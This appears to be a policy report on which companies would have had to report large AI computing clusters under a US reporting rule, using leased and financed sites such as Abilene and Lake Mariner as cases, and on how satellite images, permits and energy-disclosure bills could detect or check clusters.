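In ordinary legal usage, to possess something is to control it, whoever owns it, so a company that leases a lorry from another company possesses it. The order seems to use the word in this sense, because it asks AI developers about both the "ownership and possession" of their models' weights, as if these were different things. A company that leases chips and runs them would therefore possess the cluster, and their owner would not. The owner might still have to report acquiring them, but if it had bought the chips years earlier and leased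 them all out, it could argue that none of the three verbs applied.

It is less clear whether cloud customers possess the machines they use. They choose what the machines compute but can't move, sell or rewire them, and they usually pay for a service rather than for particular machines, so they probably don't possess them. But BIS wanted to know which companies "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" large models, and a developer with exclusive use of 100,000 rented chips has that hardware for most practical purposes.

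Landlords are easier to exclude because the draft defined a cluster as computing hardware. A company that supplies only a building, power and cooling does not hold a cluster, even though the property industry would call it a data-centre developer.

"Develop" could also cover a company that designs a cluster without owning it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* describes a project that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and owns while OpenAI controls the design. OpenAI decides how to group and connect the chips. The cluster threshold depends on those connections, so OpenAI's design determines whether there is a reportable cluster. This is a good argument that OpenAI would be developing the cluster and would have to report it, along with whichever company bought the chips.

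### An owner-operated site: Colossus II

SpaceX's Colossus II is close to the simplest case, in which one company does everything. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes facilities on Tulane Road in Memphis and Stateline Road in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX runs the machines there and uses them for its Grok models, so it would have had to report them under any reading of the order.

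Even so, it may not own all the chips. The filing discloses three leases under which a subsidiary of xAI, now part of SpaceX, rents computing equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them, and Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's description of the leases doesn't give a location for the equipment, some of which may well be at Colossus II. In that case, Valor acquired those machines and SpaceX possesses them. If both companies reported them and neither mentioned the other, BIS would count the same chips twice.

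SpaceX also has customers. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II while Anthropic was renting capacity across both Colossus sites, under an agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to the contract summary quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*. Even if these chips were H100s, they alone would exceed the cluster threshold, provided they shared one fast network.

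The evidence about training at Colossus II therefore depends on the user. SpaceX should be able to tell a regulator when Anthropic had access to its chips and how busy they were. It has little reason to hide Anthropic's activity, since it lists Anthropic among its competitors, although it would not want to lose such a large customer. No company outside SpaceX has an equivalent record of the training of Grok 5.

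A cluster's user can also change much faster than its hardware. Either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then train its own model on the same chips, and its next capacity report would be the same as the last.

### A provider's cluster for one developer: Abilene

The data centre in Abilene, Texas, is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, but OpenAI owns neither the site nor the chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the data-centre company Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site. Siegler, quoting the Financial Times, writes that Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the current capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about ten times the 16-bit threshold.

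Oracle would have had to report this cluster, because it acquired the chips and presumably runs them. OpenAI, as a customer, might have had nothing to report. Oracle could have reported everything the order required without mentioning OpenAI. From the report, BIS would have learned about one of the largest clusters in the country, but not whose models it was training.

BIS could have asked for the user's name in its follow-up questions. If it had instead read "possess" broadly and made OpenAI report too, it would have had two reports, each of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents at the same address. It might then have counted the cluster twice, unless both companies described it in the same way.

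The name "Stargate" would not have shown who should report the Abilene site, because the company called Stargate had not invested in it when the Financial Times reported on it. OpenAI now uses the name for its overall computing strategy and prefers to lease capacity from others, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. If other developers also come to prefer leasing, a register of cluster holders will increasingly list their suppliers instead of the developers themselves.

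This arrangement gives a regulator an outside source of records, because Oracle is a separate company that can measure the machines' activity. Oracle's bill to OpenAI would show little on its own, since OpenAI has the use of the whole cluster, but Oracle could record power draw and network traffic if a rule required it.

### A build-to-suit lease: TeraWulf's Kentucky campus

In a build-to-suit lease, a landlord or property developer builds a data centre to one tenant's specification, and the tenant leases it for many years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists one such lease among Anthropic's commitments. Under this 20-year lease, TeraWulf, a data-centre company, is to deliver about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, that much power would support nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

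A lease on a building does not determine who will own the chips in it. Anthropic could buy them, lease them from a financier or let a cloud provider install them, and the choice would determine who had to report. Anthropic would hold the cluster if it bought or leased the chips, but the cloud provider would hold it if the provider installed them, as at Abilene.

Anthropic has more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US data centres as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers, according to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*. It is seeking leases that would let it operate the facilities itself. If it ran the Kentucky campus this way, no cloud provider would have a log of its training there. TeraWulf would know its tenant's name and probably how much electricity the campus used, but would have no reason to record individual jobs.

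The date of the first report would also be uncertain. Under the draft, a company had to notify BIS when it was developing a cluster or planned to do so within six months. If development starts with the lease, Anthropic would have had to report the Kentucky project a year or more before any chips arrived. If development starts when engineers install the machines, the first report would come about six months before installation. BIS would want the earlier date, but a lease on an empty building is weak evidence of what the tenant will install.

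### Colocation and leased chips: Lake Mariner

Colocation means placing one's own machines in a building that another company owns and supplies with power and cooling. Traditionally, a customer rents a room or a few racks in an existing data centre. Anthropic's project at Lake Mariner, another TeraWulf site, also separates ownership of the building from ownership of the machines, but on a much larger scale and with a financing company that owns the chips.

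Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how project companies sponsored by TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion to build and own data centres with a capacity of 378 megawatts. Fluidstack rents the buildings for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for help deploying and operating the machines. Google has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

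Lake Mariner is one of five sites in the project, which have a combined capacity of 1,428 megawatts. The sites are meant to house more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic does not own either. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold the assets, contracts and debts of one transaction. A unit of the asset manager Apollo set it up, according to Quartz (2026). Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which supplies the systems, backs $30 billion of it.

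At least three companies might have had to report these machines. AI XPV Platform acquires the racks, Anthropic possesses them as the lessee, and Fluidstack helps turn them into a working cluster. Each could argue that the duty belonged to another. The platform could say it bought racks, which become a cluster only when somebody connects them. Fluidstack could say it supplied space and services for Anthropic's machines. Anthropic has the weakest argument, because it leases the hardware and decides how to use it.

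A report from AI XPV Platform would be the least informative. Its lenders care whether Anthropic pays and what the racks would fetch in a sale. Anthropic's lease payments are predictable by design, so nobody can tell from them whether the chips are training a frontier model, serving users or standing idle. Fluidstack may see more through its operating services, but how much depends on its contract and on who runs the software that assigns jobs to chips. A regulator could not assume that Fluidstack has the records a cloud provider would have.

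The racks arrive in stages, and a company would have to add each delivery to the machines already on the same network, because the threshold applies to connected machines. It might mistakenly judge each delivery separately and report none of them. Epoch AI expects the lenders to release the money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year. One-sixteenth of a gigawatt is about 63 megawatts, or roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio, which is below the threshold.

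Financiers can also become holders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom may take over the lease on the racks or arrange their sale, and Google may take over the lease on the Lake Mariner buildings. The draft would then require Broadcom to report that it had come into possession of a cluster, but its notice might not be due for three and a half months. BIS would need to know sooner if a failed developer's most powerful machines had changed hands.

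This kind of financing may spread. Apollo (2026) and its partners announced the platform with a target of more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI developers.

### Who would have reported

Colossus II and Abilene are operating. The table entries for the other projects are based on the assumption that they go ahead as planned and that Anthropic runs the Kentucky campus itself.

| Arrangement and case | Landlord | Chip owner | Operator | User | Main financier |
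|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operated: Colossus II | Apparently SpaceX | SpaceX, possibly with Valor | SpaceX | SpaceX and Anthropic, possibly Google | SpaceX, possibly with Valor |
| Provider's cluster for one developer: Abilene | Crusoe and Blue Owl | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Investors in the site; Oracle for the chips |
| Build-to-suit: Kentucky campus | TeraWulf | Anthropic or a leasing company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled by the lease |
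| Colocation: Lake Mariner buildings | TeraWulf's project companies | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack and Anthropic | Anthropic | Lenders to the project, with Google's support |
| Chips in a financing vehicle: Anthropic's TPUs | Owners of the five sites | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack and Anthropic | Anthropic | Apollo-led lenders, with Broadcom's support |

The last two rows describe overlapping parts of one project, the first focusing on the building and the second on the chips.

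| Case | Who would have had to report under the order | Does an outsider hold job-level records? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus II | SpaceX; Valor too, if it owns chips there | SpaceX for its customers; nobody for Grok | **Two reports** possible for the same machines |
| Abilene | Oracle; OpenAI only on a broad reading | Oracle, if it keeps readings from the machines | **Use unknown**: the report need not name OpenAI |
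| Kentucky campus | Anthropic; a leasing company too, if it buys the chips | No | **Nobody clearly reports** until the chips arrive |
| Lake Mariner buildings | Anthropic, Fluidstack or both; not TeraWulf | Fluidstack, perhaps in part | **Nobody clearly reports**, because each can point to the other |
| Anthropic's TPUs | AI XPV Platform as buyer, Anthropic as lessee | The platform does not | **Two reports**, and for the platform **use unknown** |

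The order would probably have produced at least one report for each working cluster, since somebody always buys the chips. But in all five cases, the buyer of at least some of the chips is or may be a company that doesn't decide what they compute, so the order was much better suited to finding hardware than to finding the developer using it.

### Clusters held abroad

The draft covered American companies "including foreign branches". Unlike a branch, which is part of the company, a subsidiary is a separate company, usually registered in the country where it operates. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's commentary, cites the draft's failure to mention subsidiaries as a sign that it excluded them. This can only be true of foreign subsidiaries, because a subsidiary organised under American law would itself be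 covered as an American company.

On Steptoe's reading, an American developer that built a cluster in Norway would have had to report it if a branch held the machines, but not if a Norwegian subsidiary did, even if the machines, staff and use were identical. BIS could have replied that the parent acquires or develops the cluster through its subsidiary, particularly if the parent chooses and pays for the chips. But a company that preferred not to report would have had the easier argument, because the draft named foreign branches and not foreign subsidiaries.

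Renting computers abroad would leave even less to report. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* lists a $10 billion contract with Volta for a data centre in Norway among Anthropic's recent deals. The contract first became public without the customer's name. Forkast News reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which declined to comment. If a European company holds the machines and Anthropic is only its cloud customer, no covered person would have had to report the cluster. The separate duty to report models would still have applied if Anthropic itself conducted a large enough training run there, but probably not if a foreign subsidiary conducted it.

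BIS may have stopped at branches because its legal authority concerned the ability of American industry to support national defence, and a cluster in Norway contributes less to that than one in Texas. But the location of the machines hardly matters if the purpose is to know what American developers can train.

A revised rule could cover any company that an American person owns or controls, as American sanctions on Iran already do. Reporting would take the companies little effort, because a parent knows what its subsidiaries have bought. Foreign law would be a greater difficulty, since the host country may restrict what the subsidiary can tell another government. The rule could limit this conflict by requiring the parent to report only the cluster's location, size and holder, not customer records.

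### Several tenants in one building

Suppose three companies each install 60,000 H100s in the same building, on separate networks. The building contains 180,000 chips, well over the threshold, but nobody has to report. This is sensible because no tenant can train a model on the other tenants' machines.

The result is worse if one developer uses all the machines. It might rent 60,000 chips from each of two cloud providers in the building and have a fast link installed between the two sets. The threshold applies to connected machines regardless of who owns them, so the chips form a single cluster of 120,000. Each provider possesses only half of it and may not know how large the other half is. The developer uses the whole cluster but, as a cloud customer, may not possess any of it. All three companies could therefore say in good faith that they had nothing to report.

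The landlord may be the only outsider who can see both halves of a cluster split between two providers. In many colocation buildings, the landlord installs the cables between tenants and charges for them, so it would know that the two providers' rooms were connected. It might not know that one developer was behind both contracts.

Financing vehicles could also divide the ownership of a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, which implies about $3.1 billion for a cluster at the threshold. A financier could put the chips for a much larger cluster into several vehicles worth $2 billion each, perhaps just to keep each group of lenders separate. None of the vehicles would have acquired a reportable cluster, but a company that leased all the chips would still have to report. A duty based on ownership alone would miss the cluster, which is a good reason to keep the word "possess"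 and define it.

### A duty on whoever controls the use

The government could require a report from the company that decides which jobs run on a cluster. OpenAI would report Abilene, and Anthropic would report its part of the Colossus sites. The register would list the companies whose training the regulator wants to know about, even when other companies own the buildings and chips.

This would work badly for ordinary cloud services. A cluster with 2,000 customers has no single user, and each customer's share may be far below the threshold. The rule would then have to require the operator to report instead. Customers may also not know the exact location of the chips they use or how the provider has connected them, so they would have to ask the provider before reporting.

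A duty on users alone would also replace Oracle's report on Abilene with one from OpenAI, the company whose statements about training the regulator may want to check. It would be better to keep Oracle's duty and add one for OpenAI. Having both reports would be useful as long as the regulator knew that they covered the same machines.

### Joint reports that name every role

Giving each cluster a number would solve that problem. The operator would file one report for the cluster, receive its number, and name the landlord, the chip owner and any user with more than a certain share of the capacity. Each of them would confirm its own entry under the same number. BIS would count the cluster once, and if two entries disagreed, it would know what to ask about.

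Outsiders currently have to work out for themselves which company owns the building, which owns the chips and which uses them. Cape Fear Advisors found Anthropic's obligations scattered across other companies' filings. It found one deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's securities filings. The companies know their counterparties, so naming them in a report would take little work.

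The paperwork would be modest even on pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's list had 25 sites above the 16-bit threshold in June 2026. Five roles at each site would mean at most about 125 entries. If each took ten hours a quarter, the total would be 5,000 hours a year, the same as BIS's estimate for the whole 2024 rule. CCIA warned that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, which would have to review a lot of information quickly. Shared numbers would spare officials some of that work, because they would no longer have to figure out which reports overlapped.

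Confidentiality is a more serious drawback. In comments on the proposed rules for cloud providers with foreign customers, the US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) argued that providers have contractual duties to limit what they disclose, and that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, prohibits them from handing over customer records without legal process. The same objections would apply if Oracle had to give BIS records about OpenAI.

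A joint report could avoid much of this conflict. The privacy law allows disclosure with the customer's consent, and here the customer would be confirming the report. Naming a company that has exclusive use of 100,000 chips is also far less intrusive than disclosing a log of what it ran. Secrecy clauses in existing contracts would still be an obstacle, as may be the case with the Norwegian deal. But a rule that applied to everyone would give companies a reason to write an exception into future contracts.

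The operator would still be answering for facts it may not know, such as whether its customer has passed the capacity on to somebody else. The rule should hold each company responsible only for its own entry. Otherwise operators would refuse to sign or demand far more information from their customers than the regulator needs.

### A duty on landlords above a power level

Landlords could report any tenant whose machines draw more than a set amount of power. Most landlords have no part in the training and little to gain from hiding a tenant. Their reports would also cover the building with two providers and one hidden developer, because the landlord would have to report the two connected rooms if their combined power draw exceeded that amount.

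The power limit would be hard to set, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. SpaceX's filing assumes 1.3 kilowatts for each H100, so a cluster of them at the 16-bit threshold would draw about 131 megawatts. A cluster of the same speed would need about 82 megawatts at Abilene's ratio and about 63 with Nvidia's Rubin chips. A limit of 100 megawatts would cover the H100 cluster but miss the two with newer chips. A limit of 50 megawatts would cover all three, but the government would have to lower it for the next generation.

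A lower limit would bring in more sites that have nothing to do with AI. Power draw does not show what kind of machine is using the electricity, and some landlords in this market, including TeraWulf and Riot, started out as bitcoin miners. They would have to report mining halls as well, or at least state that a tenant's machines were not AI chips. This is a small burden for the landlord, but it makes the report depend on what the tenant has told the landlord.

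Landlord reports would be most useful for finding unreported clusters. They should contain only the tenant's name, the address and the power supplied, and BIS could check whether a cluster report existed for the same address. They would be a poor main source of information, because a landlord can't count a tenant's chips without going through the tenant's racks.

The best arrangement is probably for the operator to file a joint report, large users and chip owners to confirm it, and landlords to send short notices as a backup. The draft could keep its verbs if the rule defined possession as the power to decide which jobs a cluster runs or to switch it off. Oracle and OpenAI would then both possess the Abilene cluster, and the cluster number would keep it from being counted twice.

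These fixes would help least at an owner-operated site. SpaceX runs the machines that train Grok 5 and decides what they do, and it apparently has no outside landlord. Valor could confirm that it leases equipment to SpaceX's subsidiary, but not what the equipment has been computing.

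## What satellite images, permits, energy filings and chip sales reveal

A cluster at the threshold needs a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can photograph the site from above, read the company's permit applications and estimate how many chips it has bought, so even SpaceX can't keep everything about Colossus II private. A regulator could use this evidence to look for unreported clusters and to check the reports it receives.

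### How Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a site

Epoch AI compiles its list of AI data centres mostly from sources that anyone can obtain. It gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and sometimes comes across one site while studying another. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

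The researchers then buy high-resolution images and look for cooling equipment (usually rows of boxes with fans on top), a line of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished work.

Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the company normally needs an air-quality permit, and its application gives the number and size of the generators. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Companies often install enough backup for the site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity roughly indicates how much power the site can use. This estimate is less reliable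 at the largest sites, where the backup increasingly covers only part of the load.

Next comes an estimate of power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to be roughly in proportion to the machines. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

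IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost the same capacity.

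The last step converts power into computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that each non-Nvidia chip, together with its share of the server, networking and other equipment, needs 1.74 times the chip's rated power. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts. Multiplying that number by the chip's 8-bit speed and dividing by the H100's gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

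Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site contains. It infers the type from its estimates of what each company had bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

The cooling estimate could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI has found closer agreement when comparing its estimates with other evidence, and it expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time. At Abilene it had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

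### A worked example: Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would fall outside an American reporting duty, but it is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out.

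That left four buildings with dense cooling, which had 286 megawatts of IT power by the model's estimate. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running, and found them at three of the four. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", a distortion that appears when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture.

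Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which gives figures for each building, puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts and projects that all four will reach 216 megawatts in December 2026. The difference between 216 and 286 megawatts seems to come from a report that only about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied, which satellite images could not have shown.

Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as roughly 0.76 H100-equivalents, they put the total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

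The top of this range is nearly four times the bottom, and the cluster threshold falls inside it. If 8-bit operations count, the threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents, and Horinger is probably above it. If 16-bit operations count, the threshold is about 101,000 and Horinger is probably below it, assuming that Huawei's chips, like the H100, are half as fast at 16 bits. An outside analyst could give a regulator reason to ask about the site, but only a count of the chips could settle whether the cluster was large enough to report.

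Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the buildings. They estimate that it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger had used about 11 per cent of them by August. This makes the Horinger estimate plausible, but the check is weak because they had already used the same sales figures to decide which chips to assume.

### How much outsiders have found

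Epoch AI's list of large data centers has grown quickly. It began with 13 American sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported more than 60 sites in July 2026, including some still under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records 86 in September, and Epoch AI counted 99 in late November.

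| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Late November to early December 2026 | 99 | 46% (range 30 to 79%) |

The range for the latest figure is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. Epoch AI estimates that total from chip sales, so the share can change when Epoch revises its estimate, even if it finds no new sites.

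*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an earlier project, had much lower coverage. Researchers collected public information, mainly from company announcements and existing lists, on about 500 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated that these systems made up 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. However, the dataset included about half of the systems used in the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

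Large training runs were therefore much easier to trace than computing in general, probably because companies like to publicise their biggest machines. This is encouraging for a regulator that cares mainly about frontier training. But the 25 runs were already publicly known, so the comparison doesn't cover training that companies kept secret, and the researchers still couldn't identify the machines behind half of them. Coverage also varied greatly between companies, with the dataset including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

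Much of the 54 per cent of capacity missing from Epoch AI's list may be in older or smaller data centres that nobody has tried to conceal. The list gives priority to large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI could therefore have found well over half of the clusters above the threshold.

Still, after a year of work, a specialist team has located less than half of the world's capacity by its own best estimate. A mandatory report would give a regulator the same information from companies that already have it, at very little cost. It would help least with the largest sites. Abilene is already well known, and a report from Oracle would mainly replace an estimate with an exact number. Reporting would help more with sites of about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below that size, and a cluster just above the reporting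 threshold may need no more than 100 megawatts.

### Could outsiders find a cluster that nobody reported?

A company building a very large cluster would have trouble hiding it. Epoch AI has found that the cooling equipment alone makes such sites easy to spot, and the company would probably also need an air-quality permit.

Somebody usually has to suggest where to look in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too much like other industrial sites. It recommends using images mainly to follow construction at a known address. Smaller clusters may be inside existing buildings, where there is no construction to follow.

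Some data centres are hard to assess even when analysts know where they are. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon presumably didn't choose this design to confuse analysts, but a company that wanted to avoid attention could copy it. However, Epoch AI expects this kind of cooling to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

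A regulator with legal powers could do better than a research group like Epoch AI, which has to wait for a newspaper story or a permit that a local government happens to put online. The regulator could, for example, ask every large electricity supplier for a list of new customers above a certain size, then look at images of those addresses.

### Checking a report against the evidence

Outside evidence is more useful once a company has declared a site, because the analyst knows the address and has a number to test.

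Satellite images can show whether a planned cluster is on schedule. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". BIS could have used the same method to check the six-month forecasts in the 2024 draft.

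Images can also reveal that a company has installed more power equipment than it has permission for. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image that October showed 12. A similar discovery at a declared cluster would give a regulator good reason to ask whether the company had also installed more chips than it declared.

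Checking the number of chips is harder. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates of Colossus's power ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. A company that declared only half of its machines would probably be caught even with estimates this rough, but one that left out a fifth probably would not. A fifth of the capacity at Abilene is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or twice the 16-bit threshold, so the margin of error at one very large site is big enough to hide a second reportable cluster.

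Estimates also change for reasons that are hard for outsiders to determine. Epoch AI has recently published two figures for the capacity of Colossus II, 1,112,000 and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX may have added machines, or Epoch AI may have revised its assumptions. A company accused of understating its capacity could reasonably cite differences of this size in its defense.

### What images cannot show

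The biggest weakness is the difficulty of identifying the chip type. A 100-megawatt data centre full of H100s has about 67,000 H100-equivalents, at the original Colossus site's ratio of speed to power. Nvidia's figures for Rubin imply about 350,000 for the same power at 8-bit precision. The two buildings could have similar cooling equipment, and an analyst who mistook one chip for the other would be wrong about computing capacity by a factor of about five.

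The construction date helps with this guess, since a hall that opened in 2024 cannot have opened with Rubin chips. But a company can later replace the machines without changing much outside the building. Analysts can sometimes learn more during construction, when the layout of the unfinished floor may show how many rows of racks it will hold.

These sources also reveal little about who owns or uses a cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. Epoch AI could measure the site's cooling towers but could not tell who had bought the chips. A permit may name the building's owner, so at a site like Abilene it would lead a regulator to the landlord, not to Oracle or OpenAI. To estimate how much capacity each developer uses, Epoch AI also has to rely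 on company disclosures, financial filings and other analysts' estimates.

Dense cooling suggests that a site is used for AI, as it did at Horinger, but doesn't prove it. A site can also mix AI chips with ordinary servers. Satellite images don't show how the chips are networked, so a site with 150,000 H100s might hold one reportable cluster or three that are too small to report.

An image also can't show which task is running. Moving fans and water vapour are signs that machines are on, and thermal cameras may soon give better ones. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart, which could help show whether a hall is busy or idle. But a hall gives off heat whether its machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a satellite that passes overhead occasionally can't track the load from hour to hour.

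### The cluster threshold in megawatts

Expressing the cluster threshold as an amount of power would be convenient because governments already collect a lot of information about electricity, but the conversion depends on the chips.

The original Colossus is a good guide to how much power a cluster of older chips needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put it at 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, able to perform 2 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second and needing about 300 megawatts. A cluster of these chips at the threshold would have half the speed and need about 150 megawatts.

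Abilene uses Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Epoch AI lists it at 824 megawatts of IT power for 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.81 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 101,000 H100-equivalents need 82 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 50 per cent, so the whole site would need 98 to 123 megawatts. The figures for Rubin below use Nvidia's estimate that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips.

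| Chips | Power for the whole site, counting 16-bit speed | Counting 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, as at Colossus | 150 MW | 75 MW |
| GB200, as at Abilene | 98–123 MW | 49–61 MW |
| Rubin | 63 MW | 14 MW |

No single power level can substitute for the cluster threshold for long, as is also true of a power limit for landlords. A 100-megawatt level would miss a cluster of Rubin chips with one and a half times the threshold speed at 16 bits, or nearly seven times the threshold speed at 8 bits.

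### What the energy bills would add

Several American proposals would make data centres report their energy use, mostly out of concern for electricity bills, water and pollution. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) in the House in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. The act would require operators of AI data centres with a rated capacity or peak load of more than 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year.

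Based on the table's figures, 50 megawatts is low enough to cover any cluster at the 16-bit threshold. For H100s, 50 megawatts corresponds to about 3.3 × 10^19 operations per second, close to the level needed to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model in 90 days. So the bill would have covered many clusters that the 2023 order left out.

Newer chips weaken this coverage. A site just under 50 megawatts could hold almost 20,000 Rubin chips. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over eight days. The bill has no provision for lowering the 50-megawatt threshold as chips improve.

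The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require the EPA to write guidelines for reporting both electricity capacity and "performance per watt", which may be the bill's most useful part for an AI regulator. If performance meant operations per second, anyone could multiply the two figures to get a site's computing power. For example, a site with 82 megawatts of computing equipment that performed 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt would be right at the cluster threshold. But the bill doesn't define performance, and the EPA might choose a measure that has little to do with a chip's theoretical speed.

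The operator would also have to give enough detail for the EPA to verify its report, and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information. Outside researchers could then compare the reports with satellite images and look for missing sites, which they could not do with the list that BIS planned to keep secret. Companies would probably argue that performance per watt was confidential, because competitors could combine it with the power figure to calculate their capacity.

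The bill's enforcement looks weak. The EPA could penalize an operator only if it was six months late in reporting, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify the amount of the penalty. The article also suggests that the bill's chances may improve when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, since Barragán sits on one of the committees responsible for it. Its supporters would first have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

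Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act (H.R. 10950), from late October 2026, would send the reports to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. Operators would have to disclose who owns a data centre and how much energy and water it uses, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). The EIA would publish information on existing and proposed sites. A company that failed to report or gave misleading information could be fined up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under the regulations that BIS planned to use.

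Satellite images can't show ownership, so Vindman's bill would fill a gap. How much it would help depends on which owner the EIA asked about. A property company often owns the building, and Edwards mentions no duty to name the owner of the chips or the developer that uses them.

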